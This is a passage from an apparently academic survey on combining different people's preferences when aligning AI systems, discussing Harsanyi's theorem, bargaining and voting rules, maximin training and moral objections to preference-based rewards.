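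Harsanyi gave a separate argument for equal weights, which he first sketched in 1953. In it, an observer chooses between policies without knowing which of society's n members he or she will be. Each policy is then a gamble with a 1/n chance of living each person's life with that person's preferences. An observer who follows expected utility theory will rank policies by the average of everyone's utilities. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi wrote that this followed "without any additional ethical postulates".

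That seems too strong. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the "veil of ignorance" famous, denied that people behind it should use probabilities, and thought they would choose the policy with the best worst position. Even if they use probabilities, ignorance alone may not make those probabilities equal. Mongin and Pivato discuss versions in which the observer has subjective probabilities of being each person. These generally produce unequal weights, and the ranking depends on which probabilities the observer holds. The observer must also be able to imagine having anybody's preferences, and Mongin and Pivato doubt that Alice could take on all the relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare.

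The result also depends on who the observer might turn out to be. Suppose the rewards in the running example are comparable utilities. If the observer is equally likely to be in group 1 or group 2, A and B are each worth 5 on average, C is worth 4 and D is worth 3. If the observer is equally likely to be in any of the three groups, A and B are each worth about 3.7, C is worth 3, and D, which the developer would have discarded as dominated, becomes the best option at 5.

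### Option C and the coin toss

Harsanyi's theorem is about a society with one consistent ranking. A related result concerns single points on the Pareto front, some of which no choice of weights will select. For the developer who counts only groups 1 and 2, A is worth (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4), and nothing dominates C. If group 1 has weight w and group 2 has weight 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C always scores 4. A's and B's scores add up to 10, so whatever the weights, at least one of them scores 5 or more and beats C.

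As the developer raises w from 0 to 1, B is the best option until w reaches 0.5 and A is the best from then on, so the compromise, C, is never selected. Non-linear rules such as Nash's, which multiplies the parties' gains, can select C when there are no lotteries, but a training method that maximizes weighted sums will not.

On a graph with group 1's utility on the horizontal axis and group 2's on the vertical axis, points with the same weighted sum lie on a downward-sloping straight line. Maximizing the sum means moving this line as far up and to the right as possible while it still touches an option. C lies below the line that joins A and B, so whatever the slope of the moving line, it touches A or B last.

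Lotteries change this by filling in the whole line between A and B. If the developer chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, group 1 expects 10p and group 2 expects 10(1 − p). With every lottery available, the set of possible expected utilities is convex, meaning it has no dents. No available point is better for both groups than a point on the Pareto front, so the available set doesn't overlap with the region above and to the right of that front point. Two convex sets that don't overlap always have a straight line between them, and its slope gives weights for which the front point has the highest possible weighted sum. Neither weight can be negative, because the line would then cut through that region.

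This is how Critch proved the result about shared machines, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) repeats the proof. The result is weaker than Harsanyi's theorem in one respect. Harsanyi's theorem gives society one set of weights for all its decisions, while the geometry shows only that each point on the Pareto front has some weights that select it.

Once lotteries are available, C is no longer on the front. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each group an expected 5, so it dominates C ex ante (before the coin lands). Ex post, one group has 10 and the other has 0, and the group with 0 will wish the developer had chosen C.

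How bad this is depends partly on how often the coin is tossed. If a household robot tosses one every morning to decide which partner's wishes to follow, each partner will get their way about half the time. But Critch's lotteries settle the policy once, at the start, so a country that loses the toss over a powerful shared AI system may lose permanently.

The calculation also assumes that the rewards are utilities for gambles. Learned rewards usually aren't, because they come from people comparing definite answers. Suppose that each group's utility for gambles is the square root of its reward. A is then worth about 3.2 to group 1, so the coin toss is worth about 1.6 to each group, while C is worth 2. Both groups would prefer C to the coin toss, and with equal weights C has the highest sum. Whether the compromise C is on the Pareto front can therefore depend on the groups' attitudes to risk,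 which the developer never asked about.

### Diamond's objection

With equal weights and the original numbers, choosing A for certain gives a total of 10 + 0 = 10, and tossing a coin between A and B gives 5 + 5 = 10. So a society that follows Harsanyi must be indifferent between them. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss seems better, because it gives group 2 a fair chance.

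Diamond objected to the independence condition, which implies that if A and B are equally good, no gamble between them can be better than either. He accepted this for individuals but not for society. The two cases do seem different, because a person who is indifferent between two desserts has no reason to want a coin toss, while society's indifference between A and B comes from balancing the interests of two groups who both care a great deal about the result.

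A defender of Harsanyi can reply that Diamond's preference is unstable. Suppose the coin lands in favour of A. Society now faces A for certain, and if a coin toss is better than that, it should toss again, and keep tossing after each result. The natural answer is that A after a fair toss differs from A without one, because group 2 had its chance. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, develop a theory along these lines, in which welfare after the event may depend on the chances people had before it. This answer seems right to me, but it means that a reward model that scores only the final result ignores those chances, which matter.

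Another way to favour the coin toss is to apply an increasing function to each person's expected utility before adding, as in a generalization that Mongin and Pivato describe. With square roots, the toss scores √5 + √5, or about 4.5, and A scores √10, or about 3.2.

None of this will satisfy someone who objects to unequal results rather than unequal chances. The toss always leaves one group with 10 and the other with 0, so this person would object to it for the same reason as A and would choose C over both. Egalitarians therefore disagree about whether the coin toss is an improvement, and its ex ante dominance over C does not address the objection of those who care about results.

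### What the utilities measure

Sen had a different objection to Harsanyi, which the economist John Weymark later made more precise. They accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. The utilities in the theorem represent preferences about gambles. Suppose someone prefers $500 for certain to a 50% chance of $1,000. Their utility must then rise more over the first $500 than over the second. This may be because the first $500 does them more good, or because both halves do them equal good and they just dislike risk. The theorem applies in both cases, so a sum of its utilities need not be a sum of well-being.

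Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the problem by supposing that utility is the square root of well-being. Total well-being is the same whether two people have five units each or one has ten and the other has none, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Harsanyi's premises would then support prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. They argue that the theorem still establishes that society's attitude to inequality has to match the correct attitude to risk. To get from there to utilitarianism, we'd need to add that a gamble is as good for a person as its expected well-being. This isn't obviously true, since it implies that a coin toss that would either double all your well-being or wipe it out is just as good for you as keeping what you have.

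In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves quotes Harsanyi's impatient reply that if social policy ought to maximize a weighted sum of these utilities anyway, refusing to call them measures of welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves agrees that this missed Sen's point, but she defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She argues that before decision theory, there was probably no precise fact about how much better one outcome was for a person than another. Harsanyi proposed a way to make such comparisons precise, and Sen had no better-defined quantity to contrast it with.

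Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, however, list several other ways to make it precise, such as asking how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, or counting the smallest differences in pleasure a person can notice. These all have assumptions of their own. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that one defence of Harsanyi had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still found the defence inadequate. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that the critics showed only that the utilities might not measure welfare, and that extra assumptions can establish that they do.

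Greaves may well be right that the dispute is largely about words, provided that we are adding up utilities for gambles. A developer who adds up learned rewards is usually adding up something else. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a large gap between two rewards means people choose one answer over the other very reliably. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so the gap may be large even if hardly anyone cares much. Harsanyi's theorem gives no support for adding numbers like these unless the developer has reason to think the numbers also track how people feel about risk.

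### When people believe different things

Harsanyi assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch and Russell show what happens if they don't, with an example about a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

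If the robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. Suppose instead that they program it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice thinks she has a 90% chance of a whole cake, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob also expects 27, so the bet dominates sharing.

A robot could instead look at the cake and then maximize a fixed weighted sum, with weight r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and splitting scores 20. The robot therefore gives Bob the whole cake if r is below 1/3, splits it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if r is above 2/3. The colour matters only if the robot uses it to break a tie at exactly 1/3 or 2/3. Even then, one of the two expects at most 20, so no fixed weights reproduce the bet.

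This is consistent with the result that every front point maximizes some weighted sum, because that result concerns the whole policy, judged in advance, with each party's expected utility calculated from that party's own beliefs. The bet does maximize such a sum. Critch and Russell prove that, to carry out the bet one step at a time, the robot must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the robot has observed. If the weights start out equal, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Alice's utility now counts nine times as much as Bob's, so she gets the cake. The robot will carry out the bet if Alice's starting weight is anywhere between 2/11 and 9/11.

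The proof treats the robot as if it were unsure which of two worlds it was in. In one, Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, and in the other, the same is true of Bob. The starting weights are the robot's initial probabilities for the two worlds. An observation to which Alice gave a higher probability than Bob did is evidence for her world, so the robot increases her weight by Bayes' rule. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, no observation can favour either of them, and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

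These shifts can be very large. After three independent observations like the colour of the cake, each of which Alice predicted with 90% confidence and Bob with 10%, her weight would be 729 times his. A party with poor forecasts may end up with almost no influence on a system it helped pay for.

Mongin proved in 1995 that the conflict is general. Mongin and Pivato explain the result for two people who have different utilities, agree about at least one comparison, and each follow expected utility theory with their own probabilities. If society also follows expected utility theory and respects the Pareto principle, the two people's probabilities must be identical. Society's expected utility has one term for a red cake and one for a green cake. A weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities has four terms, one for each person and colour, and when their beliefs and utilities both differ,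 the terms have no common factor that would reduce the four to two. So society has to give up either a single consistent set of beliefs or the ex ante Pareto principle.

Mongin's argument about spurious unanimity is a reason to give up the Pareto principle here. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but only because each expects to win and the other to lose. If the cake is red with probability p, Alice's expected utility from the bet is 30p and Bob's is 30(1 − p). These add up to 30, so at least one is 15 or less, while sharing would give each person 20. No value of p makes the bet better than sharing for both of them. Greaves reports a related argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are the final authority on their own tastes, but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference.

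I find this convincing as an objection to calling the bet a social improvement, but weaker as an objection to letting Alice and Bob make it, since adults may bet their own cake. Critch and Russell are mainly interested in whether parties will agree to share a system at all. Two nations that can't agree may race to build separate AI systems with less time for safety, and terms that look good to both sides make such a race less likely. But the agreement has to hold after one side loses its bet, and Critch and Russell note that the gains depend on the parties remaining willing to uphold it.

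They also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice it would often be better to find out who is right. Pitis (2023) makes this point in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, criticising a related proposal because its outcome is worse for society when the machine knows more than the people it serves. If the robot already has good evidence that the cake is red, a bet that relies on Bob not knowing this does not seem to serve him.

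### When people discount the future differently

Pitis's own result concerns patience, which reinforcement learning usually represents by multiplying a reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its value. Different people and objectives can have different factors, as when a household robot serves a patient wife and an impatient husband.

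Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that can either work or play each day. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work brings a reward of 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two objectives with equal weights. The possible plans have these values:

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
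| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that if the combined preferences ignore the past, no method of combining the objectives can in general follow expected utility theory, stay consistent over time, respect unanimous indifference and allow for different discount factors all at once. He fixes this by letting the weights depend on history, multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent sticks to the plan.

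This solves the procrastination problem by letting the more patient objective dominate over time. After ten days, work's weight is about 357 times that of play, although they started equal and nobody has decided that play matters less. The agent also stays bound by its principals' first-day preferences, even if those have since changed.

Pitis therefore proposes a compromise he calls historical discounting, in which the current weights gradually replace the accumulated ones. In his example, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps towards valuing occasional play. An agent fully committed to the original preferences plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by those preferences. Under one version of the compromise, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth 3.105 by the original preferences, so the first decision-maker loses about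 3% of the value and the later ones have some influence.

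## Rules for choosing one point on the front

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, but it doesn't specify the weights, and some critics think a sum allows too much inequality. Economists have proposed several other rules for choosing a single option, and AI researchers have built some of them into training methods. The rules differ in how much they favour people who are badly off, and in what a developer has to know about one person's utility compared with another's.

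### Four rules

The utilitarian rule picks the option with the highest total utility. It requires a common unit for people's utilities but not a common zero, since adding fifty to all of Ann's utilities raises every option's total by fifty and leaves the ranking unchanged. The winner is always undominated, even if some people's utilities are weighted more than others', as long as every weight is positive.

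The Nash product comes from bargaining theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked how people would divide the gains from cooperating. Each person has a disagreement point d, which is the utility that person gets if they fail to agree. Nash's rule considers only options that leave nobody below their disagreement point, and picks the one with the highest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

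Doubling Ann's utilities also doubles her disagreement point, so every product doubles and the best option stays the same. Nash's rule therefore doesn't require comparing utilities between people, although it does require specifying what happens if they don't agree. It picks an undominated option if some available option would make everyone better off than no agreement. Otherwise every product is zero and the rule can't separate good options from bad ones.

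Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility. It requires the developer to know whether one person is worse off than another, but not how large anyone's gains are. It can pick a dominated option. For example, utilities of (0, 100, 100) and (0, 0, 0) for three people tie under maximin because the lowest utility in both is 0. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on, so its choice is always undominated.

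The generalized Gini rule sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies them by positive weights that get smaller along the list, and adds the results. The weights belong to positions in the list, so swapping Ann's and Bob's utilities doesn't change the score. Moving some utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score if it narrows the gap between them. The rule always picks an undominated option, but it requires both a common unit and a common zero. It behaves like the sum when the weights are nearly equal and like maximin when nearly all the weight is on the lowest utility.

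### The rules applied to groups 1 and 2

The developer who counts only groups 1 and 2 chooses between A (10, 0), B (0, 10), C (4, 4) and D (3, 3). The sum rule picks A or B, which total 10 against C's 8. If both disagreement points are zero, Nash's rule picks the option with the highest product, which is C with 16, against 9 for D and 0 for A and B. Maximin also picks C. The Gini rule's choice depends on its weights. With 0.7 on the worse-off group and 0.3 on the other, C beats A by 4 to 3. With 0.55 and 0.45, A beats C by 4.5 to 4.

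A single formula connects three of these rules. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe work on p-means, which raise each utility to the power p, take the average, and then take the p-th root. When p is 1, the p-mean is the ordinary average, which ranks options as the sum does. As p approaches 0, it ranks options by the product of their utilities, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum utility. In this example, the developer's choice switches from A or B to C when p drops below about 0.76, and the two groups' preferences don't determine which p to use.

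Now suppose the developer can choose A with probability q and B otherwise. Group 1's expected reward is 10q and group 2's is 10(1 − q). These add up to 10 for any q, so every lottery maximizes the sum. The product, 100q(1 − q), is highest when q is one half, which is also the best value under maximin and the Gini rule. An even coin toss is therefore optimal under all four rules.

These rules agree only if the developer applies them to expected utilities. After each result of the toss, the lowest utility is 0, so the product of the utilities is also 0. A developer who scored each result after the toss and averaged the scores would go back to C under Nash's rule, maximin and the Gini rule with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for applying the Gini rule to expected returns, on the grounds that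 averaging the scores can't guarantee fairness. An egalitarian who objects to unequal results would disagree.

Doubling group 1's utilities makes A worth 20 to it but changes none of its preferences, even among gambles. The total is now 20q + 10(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1, so the sum picks A with certainty. Maximin sets 20q equal to 10(1 − q), which gives A a one-third chance. The larger numbers therefore help group 1 under the sum and hurt it under maximin. The Gini rule agrees with maximin if the worse-off group has more than two-thirds of the weight, and with the sum if it has less. Nash's rule still gives A a one-half chance.

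If, on the original scale, group 1 would get 4 without an agreement, perhaps because it could build its own system, the product becomes (10q − 4) × 10(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.7. Group 1 then expects 7 and group 2 expects 3, so each gains 3 compared with no agreement. The other rules do not use disagreement points.

| Chance of A | Sum | Nash product | Maximin | Gini (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
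| Original numbers | any | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Group 1's scale doubled | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Group 1's disagreement point raised to 4 | any | 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every lottery in this table is Pareto optimal, but the rules differ on the questions people are likely to argue over, such as how much inequality to accept, whether a stronger preference should count for more, and whether a party with good alternatives deserves a better deal. Someone who knows only that a system is Pareto optimal can't tell how its developer answered these questions.

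The disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal, is the most awkward of these. If two nations negotiate over a shared AI system, each has an alternative, and a deal that leaves one of them worse off than its alternative won't last. But users of a chatbot aren't bargaining with each other, so it is unclear what their disagreement point would be. Nash's rule also gives a group less because its alternatives are terrible, which may accurately predict how bargaining would turn out but is a poor principle of justice.

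The choice of rule can also matter less than the choice of whom to count. If group 3 is included and there are no lotteries, all four rules pick D, which has the highest sum (15), product (81) and minimum (3) and wins under the Gini rule whatever the weights. If group 3 is excluded, C dominates D, so none of the rules can pick D.

### Choosing without a common scale

Two commenters on an online AI forum disagreed about whether voting theory matters for combining people's values. The first held that a weighted sum of utilities is ideal, because every point on the Pareto front of possible joint policies maximizes some weighted sum. The second replied that the front is "a very weak constraint", since many points on it are bad, and that the hard problem is choosing between them. The first answered that if we could compare people's utilities, perhaps by measuring how much fun their brains register,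 then adding them up with weights based on that comparison would be right almost by definition.

The same commenter conceded that people's choices alone don't provide such a comparison, and gave an example. Two parties have negative utilities a and b, and the front is the curve a × b = 1. Doubling the first party's utilities and halving the second's moves the option at (−1, −1) to (−2, −½), and the option at (−½, −2) to (−1, −1). Every option moves to a different point on the same curve.

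This leaves no privileged point on the curve. Suppose a rule depends only on the available utilities and selects (−1, −1). The curve is identical after the rescaling, so the rule must select (−1, −1) again, but that point now represents a different option, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Nash's rule avoids this problem only because it also uses the utilities the parties would get if they failed to agree. If those are (−2, −2), the rescaling moves them to (−4, −1), so the two situations differ.

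Utilities in this example can be arbitrarily low. If they were bounded, we could rescale each party's utilities so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, then add them across parties. But the choice between two good options would then depend on how bad the worst available option is, even if nobody would ever choose it. The commenter found this strange, and it seems a serious drawback.

In their last reply, the critic said that finding those weights is itself a hard problem, partly because it is unclear how much inequality is too much. Earlier, the critic had suggested that people may have no better way to settle such questions than the group discussions they have always used, and that this is why voting matters. The two commenters agree more than they seem to, since both accept that the comparison between people has to come from something other than their preferences. They disagree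 mainly about whether it could come from a measurement.

### Voting on policies

Voting rules avoid the problem of scale by using only rankings. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts them to reinforcement learning. Doubling one person's reward function can change which policy has the highest total reward, even though that person's favourite policy stays the same. To avoid this, the paper measures how much someone likes a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less.

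Alamdari and colleagues measure a share of the possible policies by volume. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a many-dimensional solid, and a share is a fraction of that solid's volume. If Ann prefers a policy to 80% of the alternatives and Bob prefers it to 60%, rescaling their rewards leaves both percentages unchanged. The Borda rule maximizes the sum of these percentages, and the max-quantile rule maximizes the lowest one. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone likes at least as much as 1/e, or about 37%, of the alternatives, and that no higher figure can be guaranteed. If several policies tie, they choose the one with the highest sum of rewards, which makes the result Pareto optimal.

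The experimenters tested the rules on a simulated inspector who looks after five warehouses and can visit only one at a time. A neglected warehouse may become risky and then have an incident. Each simulated person cares about some of the warehouses, and the experimenters multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well.

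| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With ten people, leximin produced no more equal results than the sum. Leximin is meant to help the worst off, but the random factors distorted who appeared worst off. However, the test favours the voting rules because it measures inequality after converting everyone's results to a scale from 0 to 1, which treats the random factors as meaningless. If those factors reflected real differences in how much people lose from an incident, the voting rules would be discarding important information.

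The method would also be difficult to apply to language models because nearly every possible policy produces gibberish. Everyone would presumably rank any usable model above more than 99% of the alternatives, so the percentages would be informative only after somebody had decided which policies to count as serious candidates.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to apply maximin to language models. It proves that a model trained on a single reward serves a group worse the smaller the group is and the more its preferences differ from everyone else's. To sort people into groups without knowing in advance who belongs where, its method starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeats these two steps.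 Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin method produced short, positive ones. The test was an easy case because these two preferences hardly conflict.

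A larger test used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and simulated the users with GPT-4. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models with a single reward and with maximin, and measured how often each group preferred the trained models' answers to the original Tulu model's. On the same pair of groups, the minority preferred the single-reward model's answers 45% of the time and the maximin model's 60% of the time. The majority's rate also rose slightly under maximin, from 55% to 57.5%.

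Much of this improvement may come from using equal numbers of users from each group rather than from maximin. When the single reward model learned from equal numbers, the minority's figure rose from 45% to 52%, about half of the gain from maximin. For the other two pairs of groups, equal numbers produced roughly 70% and 80% of maximin's gain. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

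A more basic problem with maximin is that learned rewards have no natural zero. If a developer added ten points to all of one group's rewards, that group might never again have the lowest reward, and training would then ignore it. So the developer has to choose a zero for each group, and that choice helps determine which group maximin protects.

*MPO* (2025) points out that maximin training generalizes training on a weighted sum. The lowest of several rewards equals their lowest possible weighted average, which puts all the weight on that reward. Maximin training is therefore like maximizing a weighted sum while an opponent keeps changing the weights to minimize it. According to *MPO*, balancing competing rewards makes training unstable, and fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

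### Fairness over many decisions

A system that makes many decisions can compensate a group later for a loss now. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows why a fair system may need to remember what it has already done. Suppose one party has received 10 and the other nothing, and the system can now give them (0, 10) or (5, 5). It uses the Gini rule, with a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off party and 0.2 on the better-off one. If it considers only future rewards, (0, 10) scores 2 and (5, 5) scores 5, so it splits the reward evenly. If it also counts past rewards, the totals become (10, 10), which scores 10, and (15, 5), which scores 7, so it should give the whole reward to the party that has had nothing.

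Their method gives the agent a running total of past rewards and lets it randomize between actions. It also learns a policy for every choice of weights, so a user can decide later how strongly to favour the worst off. They argue that the best policy under the Gini rule always maximizes some weighted sum of the rewards, which would make the search much easier. This depends on lotteries, because without them the Gini rule with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 picks C in the running example, which no weighted sum picks.

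The new methods were compared with existing ones in three simulations: managing a population of sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting gold, gems and stones on a grid, and advertising seven products. The new methods had the highest Gini scores in all three, which is unsurprising because they were trained for them. Fairness didn't seem to reduce coverage of the front much. In the collecting game, the best new method's policies dominated a region of possible rewards about 39% larger than the best existing method's did. In the advertising simulation, the two regions were about the same size.

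However, the parties in these simulations are species, minerals and products. It isn't obvious that gold and stones have a claim to equal treatment, so the results show only that the method can balance several numbers, not whether those numbers represent people fairly.

### Four sets of real preferences

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compared several rules using real people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, which organization should receive donated food, which answer from a language model is better, and whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. They fitted a utility function for each person that adds up features of the options, such as a patient's years on the waiting list. They then measured how much each person would gain or lose under each rule compared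 with a random choice between the options.

One rule is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, because a person's answer matters only if they are picked, and then an honest answer gets them what they want. Standard training on human comparisons is closely related to this rule. If people face the same questions in training and in use, the trained model has the same average effect on everyone as a procedure that answers each question by picking a random annotator and copying that person's choice.

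The drawback is that random dictatorship ignores how much people care, so many mild preferences can override a few strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case it can lose almost all of the total welfare that the utilitarian sum would achieve. The losses on real preferences were smaller:

| Domain | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Choices the fitted utilities predicted |
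|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Self-driving car accidents | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The losses were larger where opinion was more evenly divided. But the fitted utilities for the car accidents predicted people's choices only a little better than chance, so some of the apparent division there may be noise.

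For the language model answers, the study covered 2,387 annotators. Some did worse under each of the utilitarian sum, standard training and random dictatorship than under random choice. The study then had the system maximize the sum while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a floor. Raising the floor as far as possible gives maximin. The floors worked, but they lowered average welfare somewhat. They give extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

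Very few people needed this extra weight, and removing any one of them from the data would have made everybody else better off. A defender of maximin would accept that loss to protect a minority with unusual values, but a developer can't easily tell such people from those whose fitted utility functions are wrong, and some annotators had made as few as 20 comparisons. The utilitarian sum raises a similar doubt because it gives more influence to people who choose more consistently, whose fitted utilities are larger.

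### Mixtures in proportion to the population

Some researchers would rather not choose a single point, and instead want a system whose answers vary in the same proportions as people's opinions. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models and give each one a share of the total weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the models that score one answer above the other have a combined weight equal to the fraction of people who prefer that answer. If 70% of people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, models with 70% of the weight should score the blunt answer higher.

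The method doesn't need data on who made which choice. It fits one reward model to the recorded percentages, fits another to the remaining errors, and so on. Halpern and colleagues tested it on four datasets against the best possible single reward, which always favours the majority's answer. Two to four reward models were enough to match the percentages better than that single reward, and using more than about six made little difference. One of the datasets used scores from other models instead of human annotators.

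The percentages of people who prefer one answer to another, taken pair by pair, don't determine how many people like each answer best. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but y is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of the second. So no method that uses only these percentages can give each answer in proportion to the number of people who like it best.

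Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to make a model give each answer in proportion to the share of people whose favourite it is, as closely as the data allow. For each answer, they find the rival it does worst against. The share of people who still prefer the answer to that rival is an upper limit on the share whose favourite it is, because anyone whose favourite it is would prefer it to every rival. The model then gives answers in proportion to these limits. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the model gives it 51% of the time, while a model that simply maximizes a single learned reward, or one trained with maximal lotteries (another voting rule), would always give it.

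Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee each group a share of this kind and also always choose an option that beats every other by majority vote. In their experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard training recommended films that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, but it never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional method recommended preferred films only 60% of the time, but it recommended every film at least 49% as often as its share of fans would justify. In three tests with a language model, that last percentage ranged from 9% to 50%, and in one test it was barely better than under ordinary preference training.

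A proportional mixture can also fall below the Pareto front. Suppose groups 1 and 2 are the same size and the developer discovers a new option worth 9 to each group. Group 1's favourite is still A and group 2's is still B, so a mixture of favourites chooses each half the time and gives each group an expected 5. The method based on upper limits would choose A, B and the new option a third of the time each, for an expected 6.3. Always choosing the new option would give both groups 9. Proportionality makes more sense when people want to see their own view represented, as in a series of answers to a contested question, than when they must all live with one decision.

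Shapira and colleagues describe a way to postpone the choice of rule by building a small portfolio of policies. For any p-mean within a wide range, at least one policy in the portfolio is close to the best available. People who can't agree on a definition of social welfare can then compare and debate the few policies in the portfolio.

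## Moral arguments for targets other than preference rewards

The rules in the last section all start from a given list of rewards and differ only in how they combine them. Some philosophers and AI researchers object to starting from that list. They think that what people prefer is at most evidence about how an AI system should treat them, so a developer could pick the fairest point on the Pareto front and still build the wrong system. If they are right, the mistake is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

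### What a recorded preference measures

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed version of this objection, starting from an ambiguity in the word "preference". A welfare preference concerns only how well a person's own life goes. An all-things-considered judgment also takes account of morality and other people. An elicited preference is whatever a particular training method records. These can conflict within one person. Someone might enjoy a cruel joke about a colleague, believe that an assistant shouldn't write such jokes, and still mark the joke as the better answer because the instructions asked which answer was funnier.

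Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. The answers may accurately measure how much users would enjoy the model, but whether a developer should build it also depends on the law and on what the writers are entitled to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. One justification comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that people should live by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Another is that everyone might prefer the veto once they properly understood its costs and benefits.

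Adding a reward for writers would not have the same effect as a veto. A model that copies freely could still be on the Pareto front, because stopping it from copying would lower the reward for readers.

Annotators who judge harm usually answer a narrow question, such as which of two answers is less harmful, so their choices are closer to expert opinions than to wishes. If most of them fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a reward model trained on their choices won't penalize those tropes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. A separate reward for each group of annotators would preserve the disagreement, but it would treat a failure to notice harm as an interest that deserves to be satisfied.

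People's choices can also conflict with their own stated wishes. Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that people say they want accurate answers but tend to reward answers that agree with them. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. People who have never had good medical advice may be satisfied with mediocre advice, and their rewards will then make a poor system look acceptable.

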